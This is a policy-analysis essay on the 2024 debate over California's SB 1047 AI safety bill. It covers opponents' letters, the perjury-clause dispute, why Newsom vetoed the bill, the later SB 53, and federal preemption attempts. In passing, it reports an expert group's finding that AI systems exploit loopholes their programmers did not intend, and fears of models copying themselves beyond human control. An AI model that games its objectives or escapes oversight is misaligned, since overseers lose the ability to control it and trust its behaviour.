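In the letter, a16z (2024), Ramaswamy replied to Wiener, who had publicly accused the firm and Y Combinator of misleading startup founders. Most of it concerned the bill's effects on startups. Wiener had said the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Ramaswamy answered that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" passed that figure, but his evidence was that several of the firm's companies had raised more than $100 million from investors. A startup that raises that much doesn't necessarily spend it all on computing power for one model. Probably no company of any size had yet trained a model that the bill would cover.

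He also pointed out that three existing models had used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. But these models, from Google, Meta and probably OpenAI, had used that much computing power in their original training, so the fine-tuning threshold did not apply to them. His stronger point was that the computing power used for training was growing about fourfold a year, which would bring more developers over a fixed limit.

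Ramaswamy argued that software companies' contracts usually limit what customers can sue for, and that the bill went well beyond this by letting the attorney general seek large penalties or a model's shutdown. A shutdown could suddenly cut off a startup that had built its product on the model. He also thought the bill's definitions were vague and that its planned advisory committee on open-source AI could only add to the burdens on open developers.

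Ramaswamy argued that the bill unconstitutionally interfered with trade between the states. Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on that trade clearly outweighs its local benefits, and Ramaswamy called the benefits to California "essentially nil" because making weapons of mass destruction was already a federal crime. Wiener had said that the bill would cover any developer doing business in California, so a developer could not avoid it by moving to Texas. Ramaswamy replied that the bill did not mention doing business in California, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders.

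A legislator could check all of these claims without knowing who had advised Wiener. Ramaswamy objected to Wiener's treating the firm as "fearmongers" but did not question Wiener's motives. He disclosed the firm's own stake, its investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI, and presented it as a sign of expertise.

### What the other letters said

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a joint letter from opponents that June, titled *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. The signers objected that developers would have to rule out misuse before training began. They also thought the cost threshold would produce odd results, since it could cover one company's model but exempt a similar one that a competitor trained for less six months later, when computing was cheaper.

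In a letter that about 140 startups signed, Y Combinator placed responsibility for misuse on "those who abuse these tools", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google predicted in a letter, which The Markup quoted, that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

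OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wanted federal rules and warned that engineers would leave the state (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* quotes the main passage). Senator Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024).

The table compares these letters with the statements by members of Congress and a September petition. "None quoted" means press reports and published replies quoted no such reference, though the document could still contain one.

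| Date (2024) | From | Names EA, the sponsors or their funders? | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | R Street Institute and allies | No | Burden of proof on developers, cost, thresholds, open source |
| June | Y Combinator and startups | None quoted | Liability for misuse, vague wording, jail |
| June | Meta | None quoted | Missing standards, open source |
| By August 12 | Google | None quoted | California would become a bad place to develop AI |
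| August 2 | a16z | No | Startups, liability, vague wording, open source, the Constitution |
| August 7 | Representative Zoe Lofgren | No | Weak evidence, hypothetical risks, open source |
| August 15 | Eight House Democrats | None quoted | Immature science, hypothetical risks, the economy |
| August 16 | Nancy Pelosi | None quoted | "Ill-informed", more harmful than helpful |
| August 19 | Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo | No | Weak evidence, open source, the federal role |
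| August 21 | OpenAI | None quoted | Federal rules instead, loss of talent |
| September | Open veto letter, main text | No | Open source, investment, small businesses |

The Y Combinator letter and the letter from the eight House Democrats are the least likely to contain a hidden reference to effective altruism. Supporters of the bill answered both letters point by point, and neither reply addressed any charge about effective altruism.

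Context Fund's letter to Wiener came close to the argument when it complained about whom the sponsors had funded. Context Fund later joined seven other groups in asking Newsom for a veto (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). In that letter, which NetChoice (2024) also published, the groups called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical".

Some opponents were friendly to Wiener. Mozilla (2024), writing with fellow open-source organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, thanked his team for listening and asked for changes. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford wrote in *Fortune* that a "kill switch" would hurt students and researchers who already had far less data and computing power than the big companies. CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted her at length.

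Several of the letters shared wording, so they were not independent judgements. R Street's coalition wrote in June that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI". The venture capitalists' association, NVCA (2024), used the same words in a letter to the Assembly in August. The September veto letter closely matched the wording of an open letter from Andreessen Horowitz that Fortune (2024) had quoted in July.

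### Lofgren, Pelosi and "hypothetical" risks

Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, was her party's senior member on the House science committee. In her August 7 letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but ample evidence that AI was already causing harm through misinformation and discrimination. She also argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could switch it off at any time.

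Lofgren disputed how likely the harms were. She would have had the same objection whoever had sponsored the bill, and better evidence about weapons could have resolved it. She also told Wiener that she was confident of his "good intentions". Her objection can still sound like a polite version of the effective-altruism argument, because existential risk is the movement's own phrase and the bill's list of harms matched its priorities.

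The eight House Democrats repeated the criticism to Newsom on August 15, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), which quotes their complaint that the bill largely ignored deepfakes and disinformation. A day later, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reports, so she too credited its backers with good intentions. People speculated publicly about Pelosi's own motives, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for her seat. She told KQED that her position "has nothing to do with elections".

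Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the most detailed case in a letter to the Assembly's speaker. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" in the latest amendments but still opposed the bill. They argued that the federal government should stop people from building biological weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. A California law could not stop a developer in another state from releasing a model that Californians could download.

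The lawmakers' footnotes cite Deborah Raji, one of the academics in Politico's story about Open Philanthropy. They used her side of that debate to argue about evidence and did not mention Open Philanthropy's funding.

Wiener drew much the same distinction in his reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He complained that "certain opponents" dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about science fiction, but he did not count her among them. He told her that the bill was about engineered diseases and attacks on the power grid, whatever one thought of existential risk. He also listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, and explained that the legislature usually addresses problems in separate bills, while Congress often combines them.

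That is a good answer to the complaint that the bill ignored everyday harms. He was less convincing when he played down existential risk, because the bill also covered serious crimes committed by a model acting with little human oversight. CAIS had supported the bill partly out of fear that models might copy themselves beyond anyone's control.

None of these nine members of Congress used the effective-altruism argument in the letters and statements above. No other elected official is known to have used it against SB 1047 in 2024, although one of the sixteen Assembly members who voted no could have done so in a little-noticed speech.

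Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the nine lawmakers that their points "clearly echo talking points" from industry (Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*). He may be right, but Lofgren and Eshoo credited the science committee's own staff of scientists and lawyers, and said the committee had held fifteen hearings dealing with AI risks since 2019. In correcting the lawmakers, Gandhi also mistakenly said that NIST, the federal standards agency, had released the testing guidance they thought didn't exist. Wiener had described it more accurately as a draft.

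Other opponents soon cited the lawmakers. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*, Kwon wrote that OpenAI was joining members of California's congressional delegation in opposing the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna. A letter from eight Democrats in Congress was probably more useful than a grant record to a company trying to persuade Democrats in Sacramento.

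### Could a developer have gone to jail?

In the most disputed sentence in the letters, Y Combinator wrote that because of the bill's perjury clause, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The version of the clause then before the Assembly required a developer to certify, under penalty of perjury, certain statements about a model's safety.

Wiener called the claim "categorically false" and a "scare tactic" in his July 1 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that the same rule against deliberate lies applies to a driver's licence application or a tax return, and that a wrong prediction about a model would not break it. He also objected to Andreessen Horowitz's milder statement that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". He thought this was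 misleading because only people who lied to the government could face criminal charges.

In the August letter, Ramaswamy defended his own firm's statement but not Y Combinator's. He accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. He was concerned that a company's officers would have to describe under oath the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, and assess the risk that their safety plan would fail to prevent them. Unlike the income on a tax return, these are judgements about the future. An officer who left out some remote danger might fear prosecution after a disaster. Ramaswamy expected companies to protect themselves by letting their lawyers list every risk they could imagine, so the state would learn less from the certificates.

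Suppose a company's tests suggest that its model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, and an officer certifies that the risk is low, but someone then uses the model to make one. An officer who believed the certificate did not commit perjury, but a prosecutor would have a good case against one who had read a memo about a failed test and hidden it. Ramaswamy's worry applies to cases in between, where the memo was ambiguous and the prosecutor doubts that the officer believed the certificate. Such cases could happen, but the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had lied.

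Y Combinator's claim was therefore wrong. Andreessen Horowitz's was literally true but left out the fact that a founder most needed to know. The firm was also inconsistent about what could lead to jail. The introduction to *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an edited podcast interview with the firm's partner Anjney Midha, correctly says that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" could lead to jail for perjury. But later, in an answer about developers' liability for what other people do with their models, Midha says that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance the technology.

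Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist, was more careful. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he warned that perjury could mean fines or jail, but added that a developer who relied on expert advice could show there was "no intent to lie". He objected mainly that the duties were unclear, and asked how a developer could know what to do if leading researchers disagreed about the "appropriate" way to protect a model. He expected some companies to hire expensive lawyers and others to hold back their best models.

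From the New World's *Block SB 1047* quotes the one official document that supported the critics, a Senate committee's estimate that counties might spend "hundreds of thousands of dollars" jailing more people because the bill expanded felony perjury. The estimate shows that jail was a real possibility under the bill, but it doesn't show that an honest mistake could lead to it.

After Wiener dropped the perjury clause in August, a San Francisco Chronicle report still described it much as Y Combinator had. The report, which Government Technology republished as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, stated as fact that developers could no longer face perjury charges if they certified a model as reasonably safe and it then ran "amok".

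Midha also exaggerated what the bill required developers to prove, saying they would have to show their models "can't possibly be used" for the dangers it listed. *Lies and deception* pointed out that the text at the time said "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or even practical certainty. In September, after Wiener lowered the standard to reasonable care, the state Chamber of Commerce and its allies still told Newsom the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" (CalChamber (2024)).

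### Why the argument rarely appeared in letters

People at Andreessen Horowitz spoke more freely elsewhere than in the August letter. Midha called worries about AI safety "largely science fiction" and the bill "blatant regulatory capture", but did not mention effective altruism. Martin Casado and Sriram Krishnan did mention it, on Krishnan's podcast. After the veto, Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom on X for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

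The September petition for a veto, *Open Letter*, had 228 signatures, including those of Yann LeCun and two partners at Andreessen Horowitz. About 75 signers added their own messages to the governor, and only one of these named effective altruism. Ron Williams, who runs the startup Kindo, wrote that funding from the movement "heavily taints the bill", called the movement a cult and brought up Bankman-Fried. He also accused Wiener of writing the bill with "foreign actors", but gave no evidence. Another signer, Jan Alberts, said supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill. The others wrote mostly about startups, open-source models and California's economy. Several complained of regulatory capture, usually by large companies.

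Two of the signers, Daniel Jeffries and Brian Chau, had attacked CAIS or its director elsewhere, but they seem to have thought that Newsom needed a different argument from the one they gave their followers. Jeffries told him that California risked regulating its startups to death, as Europe had. Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, asked him to protect open research.

They had good practical reasons to think so. Wiener could change a threshold or remove a penalty at an opponent's request, but he could not change who had advised him the year before. Several of the letters were addressed to him, and attacking his advisers would also have meant attacking his judgement. Many legislators, unlike Garry Tan's followers on X, would have needed "EA" explained to them.

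Some opponents would also have found the argument awkward to make. The Chamber of Commerce lobbies in a system where outside groups routinely sponsor bills. OpenAI had itself reportedly taken money from Open Philanthropy. And if Andreessen Horowitz had brought up Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan, it would have invited questions about its own investments.

Another possible explanation is that most opponents cared more about liability and open source than about effective altruism. The messages to Newsom support this explanation, because their writers could say whatever they liked and had no amendment to negotiate. Letters and petitions don't record what lobbyists said in private meetings, where someone could have raised the sponsors' funding. But even Pirate Wires, which published both Gorrell's article and Ball's essay, didn't mention the movement when it summed up a week of opposition in mid-August.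 Pirate Wires (2024) reported that critics feared for innovation and the state's economy because of the bill's ambiguous language, criminal penalties and kill switch.

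## Did the argument influence the veto?

The argument that SB 1047 was an effective-altruist bill could have affected the veto only by persuading Newsom himself or people who then lobbied him on other grounds. Newsom had a month to sign or veto the bill, and people on both sides tried to reach him during that time. An opponent who left effective altruism out of a letter could still have raised it on the phone.

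### The reasons Newsom gave

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of by the danger they posed. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable objection, since a small model trained on virus genetics could do more harm than a huge one that writes emails. But it was a reason to add small models to the bill, which its opponents did not want. Startups had spent the summer asking for assurances that the bill would not affect them.

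He also thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". People might assume the state had AI under control while nobody was checking the smaller systems.

Newsom complained that the bill ignored where a system was deployed and whether it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection makes sense for harms such as a faulty medical decision, which depend on how someone uses the model. It works less well for the harms SB 1047 covered, because a model that can help design a pathogen is no safer when its developer sells it for customer service.

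Finally, he would not accept a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", apparently meaning a study of how quickly AI was improving and what it might soon be able to do. He cited work by the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies as examples of policy "rooted in science and fact".

Newsom's veto message does not mention CAIS, the other sponsors, Open Philanthropy or effective altruism. Newsom referred to Wiener once, as "the author", when agreeing with him that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He called the bill "well-intentioned", as Pelosi had in August. He also rejected opponents' claims that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in dealing with it.

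Newsom's silence about the sponsors is only weak evidence that the argument didn't influence him. A governor who distrusted a bill's backers probably wouldn't say so in a formal message to the legislators who had passed it. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), written when he signed Wiener's next AI bill a year later, doesn't mention that bill's sponsors either. The phrase "science and fact" in the veto message isn't necessarily a criticism of people who had learned to fear AI from Bostrom's book. Lofgren had also asked for better evidence, without questioning anyone's motives, and the veto message treats catastrophic risk as real.

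### What he said while he was deciding

At a Salesforce conference in San Francisco on September 17, Newsom said he worried that SB 1047 would have a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported SB 1047, noted that the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent that day.

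Newsom was more candid in an interview around the same time, which appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He recalled standing backstage while two AI leaders argued about the bill and thinking, "Should I sign it, or should I not?" He said the bill had "created its own weather system", and that with bills like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

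Newsom's remark about the last caller leaves open the possibility that almost any argument influenced him, including one about effective altruists. In public, though, he repeated the argument about California's lead. He also told the conference that "many of us", including AI's strongest promoters, shared the more extreme concerns about it. He gave no sign of having been persuaded that only a fringe movement had such fears.

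### Who lobbied him

White and Korte's Politico article *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) gives the fullest account of the campaign against the bill. Opponents hired leading lobbying firms, some with people who had ties to Newsom. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, published by Transformer, which supported the bill, names one of the lobbyists as Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant who worked for Andreessen Horowitz. It also says that Ron Conway, who owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill.

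Conway was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall, according to the Los Angeles Times. Another was Eric Schmidt, whom Martin Casado had listed among the donors behind the push for AI safety, so the two groups of donors overlapped. Casado's list also included Reid Hoffman, but Hoffman praised Newsom's "leadership" after the veto.

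Some of the campaign was public. Meta held events to rally San Francisco startups against the bill, according to the National Organization for Women's *In Dreamforce 'stunt,' Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, released an AI-generated rock song that asked Newsom to "veto the chains that hold us down," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Supporters also lobbied Newsom through their Hollywood letter and a press conference of doctors and youth groups.

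Senior Democrats may have mattered more than the song. Lofgren wrote to Newsom too, and personally contacted other lawmakers before a key vote. Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, made a veto easier for him to defend within his own party. Less than an hour after the veto, she thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" instead of big tech. But Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had just criticized the bill for not covering small models.

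White and Korte mention effective altruism only once, to describe the Center for AI Policy, a group that regretted the veto. They do not report that anyone raised the movement with Newsom. Reporters might have missed a private call, but Politico had written about Open Philanthropy's influence a year before, so it would have had good reason to report it if a lobbyist had criticized the bill's donors when talking to Newsom.

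### Fei-Fei Li and the expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state write "workable guardrails" for AI. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) names them as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whom it calls the "godmother of AI"; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Tino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

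*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Teri Olle, whose group had co-sponsored the bill, told Politico that it was "ironic" to put an outspoken opponent in charge of the replacement and that she doubted anything meaningful would result. Li replied that if startup founders and academics had a conflict of interest, so did the leaders of big tech companies, who had long had "the biggest seat at the table".

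Li's appointment shows whose advice Newsom trusted, and it is the best evidence that he cared who backed an AI law. But Li had criticised the bill because it might harm open models and university research. Newsom could have chosen her because he agreed, because her reputation would protect him from criticism, or because he wanted experts whom the bill's sponsors had not supplied. Only the last reason resembles the effective-altruism argument, and he could have wanted his own experts without knowing what effective altruism was.

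The group's work suggests that the appointment was not meant to bury the subject. In June 2025 the group called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, both of which were in SB 1047. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the group also described AI systems exploiting loopholes in ways their programmers did not intend, and warned that competition was undermining safety.

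### Five explanations

People who followed the bill have offered four main explanations for the veto, and the influence of the effective-altruism argument is a possible fifth. All five can be partly true, but they lead us to expect different things.

| Why Newsom vetoed the bill | What we would expect in 2024 | What we would expect of the next bill |
|---|---|---|
| He agreed with his stated objections | He raises them while Wiener can still amend the bill | He signs a law based on evidence and on how people use AI, including small models |
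| He feared economic loss | He talks about jobs, taxes and California's lead | He signs a law that costs companies less |
| He wanted to run for president | He avoids angering powerful people in technology | He signs a popular law once it has few powerful enemies |
| Donors pressed him | He gives way to the people who helped him in the past | He signs only what they will tolerate |
| He distrusted the bill's backers | He asks who wrote the bill and who paid for it | He keeps the same people away from it, or vetoes it again |

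Wiener's account is evidence against the first explanation. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said he would have welcomed these criticisms while he could still change the bill. He also told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office during the bill's passage (*California Blinks*). This doesn't prove that Newsom made up his objections afterwards, since governors often stay out of a bill until it reaches them, but he had seven months to ask for rules on small models.

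Wiener mocked the veto message for saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He answered the demand for evidence by saying that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill. This defence relied on who wrote the bill, although his side had spent the summer arguing that a bill's origin did not matter. Wiener did not suggest that Newsom disliked the bill's sponsors.

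Mowshowitz read the veto message line by line and concluded that Newsom vetoed the bill because he worried about the industry, because companies lobbied him successfully, or because he thought it would help him become president. He wrote that he did "not buy for a second" that Newsom wanted a more comprehensive bill, since Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a stricter one. He also mentioned speculation that powerful people did not want Wiener to have a big success. He did not list distrust of effective altruists among his explanations.

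Scott Alexander agreed in Astral Codex Ten that nobody had opposed the bill for being too easy on small models. He thought Conway, Hoffman and Tan had won because they had been "optimizing for political clout for decades", while his own side had barely existed that long. Both he and Mowshowitz had a reason to prefer this kind of explanation, because losing to billionaires is more comfortable than learning that your own side's reputation led to the veto. Still, they were well placed to hear if the governor's office had complained about effective altruism, and neither mentions such a complaint.

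Defenders of the veto said Newsom was trying to protect both the public and an important industry. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, told Politico that this was "not a binary choice" and pointed to the 17 AI bills Newsom had signed. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress said that many of Newsom's constituents worked in technology and that the industry's taxes helped pay for the state's social programmes. Jim Wunderman, who led a Bay Area business coalition, thought SB 1047 "would have put the brakes" on AI in California. Mowshowitz said he found only one person, Dean Ball, who took at least some of Newsom's stated reasons as sincere.

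The economic explanation also fits Newsom's decisions on other bills. In 2023 he vetoed a bill requiring human operators in heavy driverless trucks, and he vetoed a second attempt the same weekend as SB 1047. The Teamsters union, which backed both truck bills, had no part in the argument over effective altruism. But Newsom did not always side with the industry. In September 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, which the trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had opposed.

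Fear of economic loss is hard to separate from ambition or donor pressure, because all three would have made Newsom listen to the same people. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone considering a presidential run. The political scientist Thad Kousser gave KQED a more charitable explanation, that Newsom could not predict the bill's effects and a veto may have seemed safer when many people in the industry were calling the bill dangerous.

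### SB 53 as a test

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener was its author too, and two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored it, including Encode Justice, which had become Encode AI.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Wiener | Wiener |
| Sponsors | CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |
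| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above a computing threshold that cost over $100 million | Developers of models above a computing threshold, with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it, and report on each new model |
| Model with an unreasonable risk | Developer may not release it | No such ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
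| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Safety incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

Wiener said that SB 53 focused on transparency instead of liability (Fortune, 2025). After the expert group reported in June, he changed the bill to match its recommendations more closely, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). He also worked with the governor's office and went directly to the large AI companies, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (Politico, 2025). OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it.

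Newsom's main objections to SB 1047, that it ignored small models and how models are deployed, also apply to much of SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 still selects models by computing power. Its revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, however dangerous their models, and it doesn't distinguish a model that runs a power grid from one that answers complaints. If those objections had been the reason for his veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

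Newsom's demand for evidence was better met, because an expert report preceded the new law. The law also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, which addresses his worry that rules would fall behind. A defender of Newsom could add that a crude threshold matters less when companies above it only have to publish and report information. That argument is reasonable, but it implies that the main problem in 2024 was the burden on companies.

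Newsom later signed SB 53, a frontier AI law from the same senator, on the same risks, with most of the same sponsors. That would be surprising if he had vetoed SB 1047 because he distrusted its backers. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said the group was "incredibly proud to have worked with Senator Wiener and Governor Newsom" on SB 53. Anthropic, the large developer with the closest ties to effective altruism, had a bigger part in SB 53's success than in SB 1047's progress. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, joined Chayes and Cuéllar in welcoming SB 53 as a move towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report (Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025)). Olle, who had doubted that their group would achieve anything, applauded Newsom and Wiener.

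SB 53 is an imperfect test of the argument's influence because several things changed at once. CAIS, the SB 1047 sponsor that critics had attacked most, did not sponsor SB 53. Its absence could have made the bill acceptable, although no reporting on the signature suggests this. The politics had also changed, since Donald Trump was president and Newsom could present California as acting where Washington had not.

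The bill's origin may also have mattered to Newsom. Five days before he signed SB 53, he said at an event in New York that a bill on his desk struck "the right balance", and he mentioned working with Li, Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025) took this as a possible reference to his expert group. He could describe SB 53, unlike SB 1047, as the result of a process he had started. The expert group also partly answered Ball's complaint that Sacramento heard from too few people on AI. But Newsom could prefer his own advisers to Wiener's without having any objection to effective altruists.

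### The indirect route

The argument could still have contributed to the veto if it turned founders and investors against the bill and they then lobbied on other grounds. Casado shows how this might work. On Krishnan's podcast, he had traced the bill to Bostrom's ideas and a few rich donors. At a conference in December 2024, he said investors should have a voice on AI regulation but should not lead the debate, then admitted, "I was actually driving the conversation." Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, reports that his objection there was to making developers liable.

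Garry Tan had also mocked the bill's supporters as "EA", and Y Combinator hosted an event in July where founders questioned Wiener sharply and Andrew Ng made a surprise appearance to attack the bill. So some people who distrusted effective altruists helped lead the opposition. That doesn't show that distrust caused their opposition, since both men invested in startups and had an obvious reason to dislike new liability.

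Nathan Calvin gave better evidence when he said that parts of the opposition feared the bill was a first step towards shutting down AI development. Wiener's amendments would have done little to reassure people with that fear. They might also have been more willing to believe that developers could go to jail for an honest mistake. Alexander complained that large technology companies had "ignored the concessions" in the bill, as we would expect if some opponents did not trust the people who made them.

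The best-known versions of the argument probably did not start the campaign. Y Combinator and R Street's coalition wrote their letters in June, before Gorrell's article in July and Ball's essay in August. Hostility to effective altruism went back at least to Altman's dismissal, so it could have influenced founders from the beginning. But no prominent founder or investor seems to have said they would have accepted the same bill from different people.

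Events in 2025 suggest that the opponents objected mostly to the bill's content. When Wiener took out the heaviest duties, OpenAI and Meta stopped opposing him in public, even though most of his sponsors were the same. Andreessen Horowitz still complained, but its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised "some thoughtful provisions" for startups and objected to the state regulating how companies develop AI. The Chamber of Progress and other trade groups again asked for a veto, but this time Newsom refused.

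Even Ball wrote after the veto that the AI safety movement, which had backed the bill, was "a long-term friend" of people who wanted technological progress. In the same essay, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, he suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as whistleblower protections or transparency requirements, both of which SB 53 later contained. He expected "something sensible" to result if the movement made a real effort.

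The evidence for the indirect route is weakest at the step closest to Newsom. Conway was among the opponents with the best access to him, but Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. Conway's reason could have been his investments, a general belief in innovation or a dislike of effective altruists, but none of his known statements point to the third.

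## The argument in the federal fights over state AI laws

Many opponents of SB 1047 had said that Congress, not California, should regulate AI. In 2025 several of them asked Congress to stop the states from regulating it, which lawyers call federal preemption. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, so Congress could have used one provision in a budget bill to block SB 53 before Newsom signed it, along with AI laws already in force in other states, without replacing any of them.

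In the federal fights over state AI laws, the effective-altruism argument would be that such laws in general deserve distrust because the movement backs them. Politicians could have repeated phrases from the 2024 campaign against SB 1047 without knowing where they came from, and people from that campaign could have moved to Washington and made quite different arguments there. Neither would show that the effective-altruism argument changed a vote.

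| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the Republican budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November–December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Congress passed the bill without it |
| December 2025 | Executive order by President Trump | States kept regulating AI |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft with a three-year preemption | Congress has not passed it |

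### The Senate vote of July 2025

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, according to PBS. The House put a ten-year version into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators led by Cruz then rewrote it to comply with the Senate's rules, according to Inside Privacy. Under the new text, states that enforced their AI laws could lose federal broadband grants. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that this put $42 billion at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

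Most of the companies that wanted preemption had also fought SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had each asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" national framework. Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman also supported Cruz's moratorium, as Bellan and Zeff reported in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (2025).

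They argued publicly that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and that the cost would help China win the race to build AI. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, said that a patchwork "would strangle innovation & crush startups", in an endorsement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The Daily BS (2025) quotes Cruz as saying that a Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". He added a cultural complaint, that such a Republican might as well wear a T-shirt supporting "the DEI speech police".

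None of these statements mentions effective altruism or SB 1047. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, was preparing advertisements for Newsmax and Fox News's streaming service about conservatives, including Cruz, who had once worried about superhuman AI "going rogue". It would therefore have been awkward for Cruz to dismiss that worry as the eccentric belief of a few donors.

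The argument about effective altruism also fit the moratorium's opponents poorly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* begins with a coalition of more than 130 organisations working on children's online safety and consumer protection. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect the state's musicians. A group of California House Democrats (2025) sent "strong objections", although nine Democrats in the state's delegation had opposed SB 1047 the year before. Someone could think SB 1047 was a bad bill and still want California to be free to write a better one.

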